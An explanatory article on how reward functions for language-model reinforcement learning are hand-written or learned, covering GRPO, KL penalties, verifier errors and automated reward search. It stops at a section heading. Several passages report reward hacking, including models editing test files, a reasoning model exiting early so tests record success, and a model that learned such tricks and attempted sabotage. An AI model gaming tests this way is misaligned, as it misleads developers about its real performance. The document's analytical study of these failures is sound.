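# Learning reward functions automatically for language-model reinforcement learning, and whether it reduces the bias of hand-written rewards

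## What is a reward function for a language model, and what does it mean to learn one?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward function is the rule that produces the scores. In chess or Go, the result of the game provides the reward. Text generation has no built-in equivalent, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes it as a decision problem in which only the reward is missing. Developers have to make a reward function, from rules where a rule can check the result, as in mathematics and code, and from data nearly everywhere else.

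Training pushes a model towards whatever its reward favours, including the designer's mistakes. If the reward favours long answers, for example, the model learns to write long answers. Much research therefore tries to learn the reward automatically, by fitting it to people's preferences, inferring it from expert work, searching over candidate programs, or asking a language model to write the grading criteria. Researchers hope that a learned reward will be less biased than a hand-written one. Judging whether it is requires understanding how a score changes a model and which parts of the reward are actually learned. It also requires specifying which kind of bias is meant, because the word covers at least three different faults.

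### One training step

Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y. It writes y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but usually receives a reward only for the finished answer.

In each step, the training program samples several answers to a prompt from the policy and scores each one with the reward function. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring answers more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so, and moves on to new prompts. The model's only feedback is the scores on its own answers; it is never shown a correct solution. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek-AI trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question.

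"Better-scoring" needs a point of comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. If G answers receive rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If four answers to a maths problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5 if one divides by G inside the square root, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the update raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers that of the two wrong ones. Software that divides by G − 1 gets advantages of about ±0.87 instead, which makes no important difference. Every token in an answer gets the whole answer's advantage, so training also reinforces any pointless detour in a correct solution.

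If only one of the four had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58 each, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four score the same, the advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) connects this weakness with questions that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.

The same arithmetic explains why the starting model matters so much. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried to teach several models to produce one film quotation, with a reward given only for the complete line. Qwen2-7B, which already produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The policy can't be rewarded for an answer it never samples. The researchers argue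 that a denser reward, which gives credit for partial matches, can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. But someone or something has to decide what counts as progress towards a good answer, and that decision can also be wrong.

### The charge for drifting

When reward is the only training objective, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on the few that tie for highest, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This is true even if the reward is perfect. In practice, the text becomes more repetitive and less fluent.

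The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. The objective becomes

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours answers that the old one rarely gave. This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a training method of their own:

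π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this reweighting as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose the reference policy gives good answers 1% of the time, and that good answers earn a reward of 1 and all others 0. With β = 1, the solution raises the share of good answers to 2.7%. With β = 0.1, it raises the share to 99.6%. β is the weight on the KL term, so a smaller β lets the reward move the policy further from the reference. Papers use the letter β both for this weight and for its inverse. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) first writes the solution with exp(r/λ), where λ weights the KL term, and then switches to exp(βr), where a larger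 β gives the reward *more* influence. From here on, β always means the KL weight, as in the formula above.

Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so developers use algorithms such as GRPO to approximate the formula's optimum from samples, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, which changes how much reward counts relative to the penalty for drift. That penalty's weight, β, is often tiny or zero. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 0.001, and its developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured drift since the last replacement rather than since the start of training. Many GRPO implementations set β to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). In those runs, nothing in the objective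 itself holds the model near its starting point, so the result depends more on the quality of the reward.

The formula implies that only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they lead to the same optimal policy and predict the same preferences between answers. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether a given answer's reward is 3 or 300, but the optimal policy does not depend on this absolute level.

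### Who fixes what

Developers mostly speak of two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a neural network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people prefer. Its output serves as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that replaces the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward if the answer is verified as correct and nothing otherwise. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where and What to Reward?* that RLVR needs a reference answer for every prompt, while a reward model doesn't and can score open-ended conversation.

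Real reward functions can combine hand-written and learned parts, so the split between RLVR and RLHF only roughly matches the split between hand-written and learned rewards. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* was a neural network, but its training labels came from a rule that judged answers right or wrong, so the network learned to imitate that rule. One of the verifiers that Yin and colleagues use is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that decides whether two answers match. A hand-set scale then converts its decision into a reward of +1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 when the model finds no final answer to compare.

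It is more useful to ask who chooses each part of a reward: the goal, the features that count towards it, the weight on each feature, and the data.

| Reward | Goal | Features | Weights | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | The designer | The designer, usually just the final answer | The designer | People or existing datasets supply questions and reference answers |
| Searched reward program | The designer, by choosing what the search must improve | The search, often out of small hand-written scoring functions | The search | The designer picks the tasks for testing candidates |
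| Reward model | Whoever instructs the raters, and the raters themselves | The network, during training | The network, during training | The designer picks prompts and answers; people or a judge model compare them |
| Generated rubric | The designer, through instructions to the model that writes the criteria | The writing model | The writing model, or a fixed scheme from the designer | The designer supplies prompts and any reference material |

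People set the goal in every row, if only by deciding what to ask the raters. Automation mostly takes over choosing the features and their weights. Both are readable in the code of a program found by search, but hard to read in a reward model, which stores them inside a network. A rubric is partly readable. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for example, a language model scores each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and GRPO trains on the result. Anyone can read the criteria, but a model judges whether an answer meets them.

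The weights in a hand-written reward deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used a very simple hand-written reward that gave equal weight to an accuracy check and a format check for putting the reasoning inside set tags. If each check is worth 1 point, a correct answer with the tags scores 2, a correct answer without them 1, a wrong answer with them 1, and a wrong answer without them 0. GRPO turns those four scores into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so in that group a correct answer without the tags gets the same advantage as a wrong answer with them. Presumably nobody at DeepSeek-AI thinks those two answers are equally good, but the equal weights treat them that way. A search over weights might well find a better balance, provided that the signal guiding it distinguishes the two cases.

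### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

All of these rewards are proxies. Each is something a computer can calculate in place of the quality the designers want, such as the soundness of a proof or the usefulness of advice. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to rank answers in the order that the true objective would. By that definition, almost every reward in use is misspecified for some answers. Whether this matters depends on whether training leads the model to produce those answers.

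*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without raising the quality it stands for. Formal definitions differ in strictness. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), under which a proxy is unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward. Over the set of all randomised policies, two reward functions meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless for training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

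*Countdown-Code* (2026) applies the idea to single attempts. The model must solve an arithmetic puzzle by writing code, and the proxy reward is 1 if a test file reports success. But the model can edit the test file. An attempt counts as a hack when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

These definitions can disagree about the same training run. Suppose a model solves 40% of its problems before training. Afterwards it still solves 40% but passes the tests on 90%, so half of all its attempts are now hacks in the *Countdown-Code* sense. Laidlaw and colleagues' criterion does not count this as reward hacking, because the true reward has not fallen below its starting level. The broad definition does, and that seems right, because the developers would have seen the score rise and concluded that training was working.

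### Three meanings of bias

The bias of a reward function is a systematic difference between what it scores highly and what its designers or users want. It can arise in three ways, which need very different remedies.

A reward has a *specification error* when it rewards the wrong goal or leaves out part of the right one. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward contained no term for readability, and the model mixed English and Chinese within the same chain of reasoning. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced accuracy.

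*Reliance on an irrelevant feature* happens when the goal is right but the reward depends on something that only tends to accompany it. If raters often prefer the longer of two answers because it is more thorough, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. DeepSeek-AI tried to prevent this when it built a reward model for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers. Another of its language models, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order so that position would not affect the result. The developers also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar across the dataset. These precautions don't protect against irrelevant features that the developers didn't suspect.

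A *value lean* is a tilt towards some people's preferences over others'. Fitting the raters' judgments more accurately does not remove it, because a reward model can predict its raters perfectly and still be a poor guide to what other users want. Korbak and colleagues note that most RLHF studies up to 2022 recruited raters either from the United States alone or from the United States and Southeast Asia. In two well-known studies they cite, raters agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness, but some surely comes from real differences of opinion, and where opinions differ, there is no single correct reward for the model to learn.

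Automation can reduce one of these and increase another. An answer check that reads only the final result cannot reward a confident tone, but it also leaves out everything else about the answer, including clarity and tact. A reward model can include those qualities in the score, which corrects part of the specification error, but the score then also reflects the network's irrelevant features and the raters' biases. Replacing the raters with an AI judge changes the source of that bias but does not remove it. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that the reward then inherits the judge model's blind spots and linguistic biases.

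DeepSeek-AI used both kinds of reward in one model. It kept rules for mathematics, code and logic, because it had found neural reward models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and used reward models for general requests, for which it had no rules. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, it applied the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

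## How do hand-written rewards go wrong?

The simplest hand-written reward gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Most developers add other terms, such as a bonus for the right format or a penalty for mixing languages, and adjust the weights until training works as intended. Both the basic check and the added terms can go wrong.

### Bonuses that compete with the goal

In the earlier group of four answers to a maths problem, the rewards were 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages were +1, −1, −1 and +1. If we add a bonus of 0.5 for correct formatting, and only the second answer, which is wrong, earns it, the rewards become 1, 0.5, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.625 and their standard deviation is about 0.41, so the advantages become +0.90, −0.30, −1.51 and +0.90. The penalty for the well-formatted wrong answer shrinks by 70%, and the penalty for the other wrong answer grows by about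 half, although that answer has not changed.

The bonus does more harm on problems the model can't yet solve, where no answer in the group is correct and format is the only source of reward. Without the bonus, all four rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing. With it, the rewards are 0, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the well-formatted wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73, exactly what a lone correct answer would get. Shrinking the bonus doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and a bonus of 0.01 produces practically the same advantage.

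Format bonuses tend to stop affecting training once the model learns the format. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, notes that the format reward in one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, reached its maximum within about 60 steps. Once every answer has the right format, the bonus adds the same amount to each answer's reward and cancels out of the advantage. The survey also found no rigorous experiment showing that format rewards help.

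Reward terms that rarely reach their maximum keep competing with the goal throughout training. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, uses a reward with fixed weights: 0.5 for meeting a list of content criteria, 0.2 for format, 0.2 for citation quality and 0.1 for use of the search tool. Full marks for format are therefore worth 40% of full marks for content. That ratio may be right, but it seems hard to verify.

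One remedy is to add the extra terms only when the answer is correct. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends this kind of gate when a model starts to exploit a reward with several terms, and mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In the example above, a gate returns the reward for the well-formatted wrong answer to −1. But a model that can't solve any of the problems then no longer learns the format. The designer may have added the bonus to teach the format, because a checker has to find an answer before it can mark it.

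### Correct answers marked wrong

A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer from the model's text, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. Each step can fail on a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". A typical rule accepts "No" but gives zero reward to "No, quantum physics is not deterministic; it is probabilistic", which is arguably the better answer.

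Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often this happens in mathematics. They collected 8,000 model answers to problems from four training datasets and had GPT-4o label each as right or wrong; its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels. They then ran three widely used rule-based verifiers on the answers from one strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but the verifiers rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, one verifier rejected 53% of the correct answers. The verifiers also rejected correct answers from stronger models more often, partly because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

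*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38.5% of rejected answers were in fact correct. This figure has a different denominator from the previous, much lower one, but the two are consistent. If a model solves 80% of its problems and the verifier rejects 14% of the correct answers, about 36% of all rejections are mistakes. If the model solves 95%, the figure is 73%. So even if a verifier's error rate stays constant, its rejections become less reliable as the model improves.

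These mistakes affect training in two ways. First, GRPO learns nothing from a problem the policy has solved if the verifier rejects every correct answer. This happened for about 15% of prompts at one early stage in the runs that Xu and colleagues examined, where the verifier found no correct answer for 50% of prompts and the true figure was about 35%. Second, training can make a correct answer less likely because of how it was written. If the verifier misses one of the two correct answers in the group of four, the advantage of that answer falls from +1 to −0.58.

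Many of the causes are trivial. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and checked whether four verifiers still accepted them. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. With the default settings of Math-Verify, a library that Huang and colleagues also tested, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Models don't produce these rewrites at the rates Xin did, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often training goes wrong. But results do depend on the verifier's configuration, which few papers report. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the answer pairs.

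Adding a language model as a second check recovers some of the losses. Huang and colleagues passed every answer that the rules rejected to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a test set of such answers, the model recovered only about half of the correct ones, and about a third of those it accepted were wrong. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the combined verifier averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with rules alone. Training took about a quarter longer. On the science data, where the rules missed more, the gain was 3.6 points. Some of the model-based verifiers they tried could be gamed, so a verifier can't be chosen on accuracy alone.

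### Everything the final answer leaves out

Even a perfect answer check would not measure most of what a user sees. Besides mixing languages, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to training only on reasoning problems.

Even when a program can check every requirement, a single pass-or-fail score discards most of the information from those checks. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, describe a request for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". An answer that meets two of the three requirements scores zero, the same as an answer that meets none, and the score does not show which requirement failed.

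For models that act over many steps, the check also doesn't measure how the model reached its result. A coding agent might pass the tests after a sensible investigation or after a long series of random edits, and it would earn the same reward either way. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a second model to grade the agents' behaviour against a rubric, and these grades helped determine which attempts to train on. Undesirable behaviour became less common and results on held-out tasks improved, though people still had to design the rubric largely by hand.

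Designers also leave terms out of a reward deliberately. DeepSeek-AI placed no constraint on the content of R1-Zero's reasoning because it suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the model could discover. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model began to check and revise its own work without any reward for doing so. A reward term for "good reasoning" might have prevented some of these changes.

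### Tuning by trial and error

Designers usually choose a reward's terms and weights by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of this method in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had used it for their latest reward.

Their experiments used a small grid world rather than a language model. An agent has to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Each reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. Then they changed one training setting and ranked them again.

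The rankings were almost unrelated. Rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between two values of the discount factor (how much the agent values later rewards) and 0.11 between two learning rates. For 107 expert-written reward functions, the correlations between pairs of learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Random variation between runs lowers these correlations somewhat, but it can't explain the extreme cases. When the researchers ran one of those cases 1,000 times, the same reward function kept the agent fed several times longer under one discount factor than under the other.

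They also asked 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience to design a reward for this task. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger would have worked with every available algorithm, but 97% of the participants added to it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports the same preference: 10 of 11 people tuning a reward for a simulated lunar lander chose one with frequent feedback over one that rewarded only the outcome. In the grid world, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy was not the one they intended, at least when food and water were far apart. One participant gave a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward is to stand by the water and drink forever.

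Most participants had set rewards by judging how good each situation was, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time. This mistake can occur when an agent receives a reward at every step, but not when a language model receives one reward per finished answer.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants who submitted a workable reward had overfitted it, meaning they had tried and dropped a reward that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is broad, because the reward they submitted may still have been the best one for their own settings, so the correlations are stronger evidence.

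How far this applies to language models is uncertain, but the 0.01 format bonus shows the same dependence. It would hardly matter under an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but under GRPO, which does, it dominates the training signal in every group without a correct answer. A program that tests candidate rewards with a single algorithm can overfit to that algorithm, just as a person can. Booth and colleagues suggest searching over rewards and training settings together.

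### Gaming the tests

Programs that check code usually run it against unit tests, small programs that compare its output with the expected result. A model can pass these tests without solving the problem, as in *Countdown-Code*, where it could edit the test file. That environment was purpose-built, but OpenAI and Anthropic have documented similar behaviour in their own training. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a reasoning model learned to end the program before all the tests had run, in a way that the system recorded as success. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers told a model about such tricks and then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks could work. The model learned to use them and also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including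 attempting sabotage.

Even without tampering, tests can be too weak. Xin cites a 2026 study by Rajan that found that the tests for 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, accept an incorrect fix. One of the mathematics verifiers Xin audited is also too lenient. It accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference answer, so it rejected every off-by-one error when the answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the answer was 10,000 or more.

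*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the hand-written rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Nine trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple scripts, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well. The scripts involved no learning, so the fault had to lie in the reward.

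It is less clear how much damage leaky tests do in practice. Xin also cites Zhang (2026), a preregistered comparison of leaky and hardened tests in code training that found only limited effects. The damage depends a lot on what the model can change. A model can change only its answer when a rule compares that short answer with a stored reference, but code that a test suite runs may be able to interfere with the test.

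### The case for written rewards

Despite these problems, many developers prefer a written check wherever one is possible, and for good reasons. It takes very little compute, and with the same software and settings it gives the same result every time. People can also read it. The 10,000 threshold that Xin found came from a single tolerance value in the code, which anyone could change; a comparable quirk in a neural network would be much harder to locate and repair. Opening an answer with an assurance that it is correct also has no effect on a numerical comparison, but it led several of the model-based verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested to accept wrong answers.

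The rule-based verifiers in that study mostly failed by withholding reward from correct answers, which wastes data and pushes the model towards conventional notation. They rarely rewarded wrong answers. A verifier that accepts wrong answers in a predictable pattern is more dangerous, because the model will learn to produce those answers during training.

DeepSeek-AI made much the same case in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), preferring rules wherever possible because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". The company also ruled out neural reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning training, citing both reward hacking and the need to retrain such models, which takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

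The company has since made more use of learned rewards, but not obviously for the same tasks. According to the model card for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained separate expert models for different domains with fine-tuning and GRPO, then combined them into one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds that for tasks that are hard to verify, V4's training used rubrics and a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its assessment. R1's training divided tasks in much the same way.

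## Can a language model write reward code that beats hand-written code?

People who design a reward by trial and error write a function, train on it, look at the result and revise. A computer can run the same cycle. An *inner loop* trains a policy on one candidate reward, and an *outer loop* measures how well that policy does and uses the result to choose or write the next candidates. The search looks for the reward

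R* = argmax_R F(A(R))

Here A(R) is the policy that the training algorithm A produces with reward R, and F is a separate measure of success, which researchers often call the *fitness function*. F might be a robot's running speed or the share of test problems a language model solves.

A policy that never succeeds learns nothing from training on F directly. R can also reward intermediate steps, and the search evaluates those rewards by their results instead of by a designer's intuition. But the search can't correct flaws in F, such as the omission of something that users care about.

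### From grid worlds to robots

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined this two-level problem and solved a small case by exhaustive search over 3,240 reward functions, using the hunger-and-thirst grid world that Booth and colleagues later adapted. They found that a good reward need not look much like the goal. F counted only the steps without hunger, but the best reward gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Every function that beat the best reward ignoring thirst included some such extra penalty. The penalty helps because it sends the agent to the water, which it needs before it can eat, but it has to be small. Results were best when being thirsty added 0.04 to the penalty, and some rewards that put more weight on relieving thirst produced agents that were rarely thirsty but did worse at avoiding hunger.

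*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming, which mutates and recombines small programs and keeps those that score best. This found a better reward in the same world, and adding irrelevant input variables slowed it only a little. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) identified short agent lifetimes as one setting where such searches should be especially useful, since a reward that speeds up learning matters most when there is little time to learn.

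In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions in Python from a short description of a robot task and the parts of the simulator's code that define what the robot can observe and do. The system trained a policy on each function and measured F. GPT-4 then received the best function, with a text summary of its training, and wrote 16 revisions. The summary tracks F and each term of the reward during training, so it can show, for example, that a term never changed. When Ma and colleagues removed the figures for individual terms, average scores on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. They ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 functions, so one task could take 400 training runs.

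The Eureka paper compares the method's rewards with those that reinforcement-learning researchers had written for the same 29 simulated tasks. It reports that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because the detailed results show that Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks from one benchmark and 15 of 20 from another, or 24 of 29 in total.

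The comparison is otherwise fairly careful. Ma and colleagues retrained each final reward five times so that one lucky run couldn't decide the outcome, and they used training settings tuned for the experts' rewards. But the experts probably didn't get 400 attempts, so the result shows that a language model given many attempts can beat existing expert code, not that it is better at designing any single reward. When the search started from the experts' own functions, it beat both the experts and the ordinary search on every task tried. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at picking the relevant variables but less good at turning them into a reward, which fits what Booth and colleagues observed.

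In their experiment with a running humanoid, a person replaced the automatic summary with written comments on how the robot moved. The robot ran a bit slower than the one from the ordinary search, but its gait was safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 users preferred it. The ordinary search had found a good reward for F, but F did not measure everything people wanted from a running robot.

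### Better searches, and a search without a human measure

Most later work on robots aims to make better use of each training run. Eureka builds each new batch on the best candidate from the last one. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every candidate in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs, to choose which one to develop next. The search balances candidates that scored well against branches it has barely explored. The language model may then change a reward's structure, adjust its weights, or borrow terms from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree.

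On seven tasks, with 80 candidates per method and GPT-4o writing the code, the reported average score is 2.68 for RF-Agent and 2.00 for Eureka, where 0 is the result of training on F directly and 1 is the result of the experts' reward. But more than half of RF-Agent's total comes from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The expert reward for that task did little better than F, and the scale divides by that small difference, so RF-Agent scores 10.7 on it. Without the cabinet task, the averages are about 1.34 and 1.19. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, they are about 1.25 and 0.83, so a better search seems to help most when the model writing the code is weaker.

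Other papers divide the work differently. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) let the language model write the terms of a reward but set the weights with Bayesian optimisation, a numerical search method, because they found language models poor at tuning numbers. *EvoNav* (2026) ranks candidate rewards for robot navigation by correlation scores before using any of them in training. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into simple subtasks so that each needs only a simple reward.

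All of these searches need a measure of success. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to avoid relying on people to supply one. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a language model reads a plain description of the robot and its task and writes its own success metrics as code. The system then chooses the best candidate by a vote across three of these metrics.

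Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt's whole search ten times on each of five tasks, using a small model, and did the same with Eureka. On average, both methods produced worse rewards than the simulator's default on every task. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten runs beat the default on four of the five tasks. But they chose that run using human-written measures, which LEARN-Opt was meant to do without, and the scores they report are the same ones they used to choose it. When they also supplied human-written measures during the search, average results improved.

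How well the rewards worked also depended partly on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run. On the cabinet task, robots trained with LEARN-Opt's ten rewards kept the drawer open for an average of 36% of the time with the seed used in the search, and 15% with new seeds. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to reuse the reward, but someone who only wants one trained robot can keep the policy and discard the reward.

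When nobody can write down F, examples of expert behaviour can replace it. *GRACE* (2025) uses such examples to evolve reward code that distinguishes expert behaviour from other behaviour.

### Reward search for mathematical reasoning

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) applied this loop to language-model reasoning in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model from Meta, on GSM8K, which has 7,473 grade-school math word problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

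Every run keeps three hand-written rewards. Two of them together give up to 5 points for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. The third scores the answer, giving 3 points if it is right, 0.5 or 0.9 if it is close, −1.5 if it is wrong, and −2.5 if there is no answer to read. A response with all its tags therefore scores 8 if the answer is correct and 3.5 if it is clearly wrong, while a response without any tags scores −6.5. Correct tags thus add 10 points, and a correct answer adds another 4.5.

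Each of the five rounds works as follows:

1. Kimi K2, a language model from the company Moonshot AI, sees 20 training problems with their answers, an example reward function and the names of all earlier rewards. It writes ten new reward functions.
2. A checking program runs each function in isolation and rejects any that use forbidden code or return the wrong kind of output.
3. The training program adds each surviving function to the three hand-written rewards and trains a fresh copy of the policy for 500 GRPO steps, with four answers per problem.
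4. The trained policy answers all 1,319 test problems, and the results determine the function's rank.
5. Kimi K2 receives the ranking, with each function's name and scores, and instructions to cover aspects of reasoning that earlier rewards missed.

The whole search produced 50 rewards in about 40 hours on one consumer graphics card. Ahmadi and colleagues then summed several of these rewards to form *ensembles* and trained on those, again keeping the hand-written rewards switched on.

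They rank rewards by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of readable answers that are correct. They define recall as the share of correct answers among responses that are either correct or unreadable. Since every response is correct, wrong or unreadable, F1 equals 2a/(1 + a), where a is plain accuracy. F1 therefore ranks rewards in the same order as accuracy but gives larger numbers. Below, "strict" accuracy requires the answer to be in the right tags, while "flexible" accuracy also accepts a number elsewhere in the response.

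| Rewards added to the three hand-written ones | F1 | Strict accuracy | Flexible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.609 | 43.8% | Not reported |
| Best single reward | 0.787 | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Top three | 0.738 | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| Five, the best ensemble (one from each round) | 0.795 | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Five at random | 0.047 | 2.4% | Not reported |

The best ensemble beats the hand-written rewards by 22 points, but the best single reward achieves nearly all of that gain. When Ahmadi and colleagues trained the ensemble with two more seeds, its average over three runs was 64.6%, slightly below the single reward's 64.9%. Their claim that combining rewards gives a stronger signal than the best reward alone therefore has little support.

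They also credit the feedback between rounds, because the mean F1 of the candidates rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last. With ten rewards per round, chance could easily produce that rise. A single reward that scores 0.06 instead of 0.60 lowers its round's mean by 0.054, more than the whole improvement. The median also rose overall, and the three best rewards came from the last two rounds, which is weak evidence that the feedback helped. A proper test would compare these 50 rewards with 50 that Kimi K2 wrote without seeing any scores.

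The five random rewards can't substitute for that test, although Ahmadi and colleagues use them that way. The five came from the same pool, so the feedback had helped shape them too, and the comparison only tests whether choosing among finished rewards helps. It also relies on a single random draw, which included one of three rewards that wreck training. About 72% of random draws would include none of the three. The result shows that one bad reward can ruin a sum of eight, but it gives little evidence about how five typical ones would do.

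### What the rewards paid for

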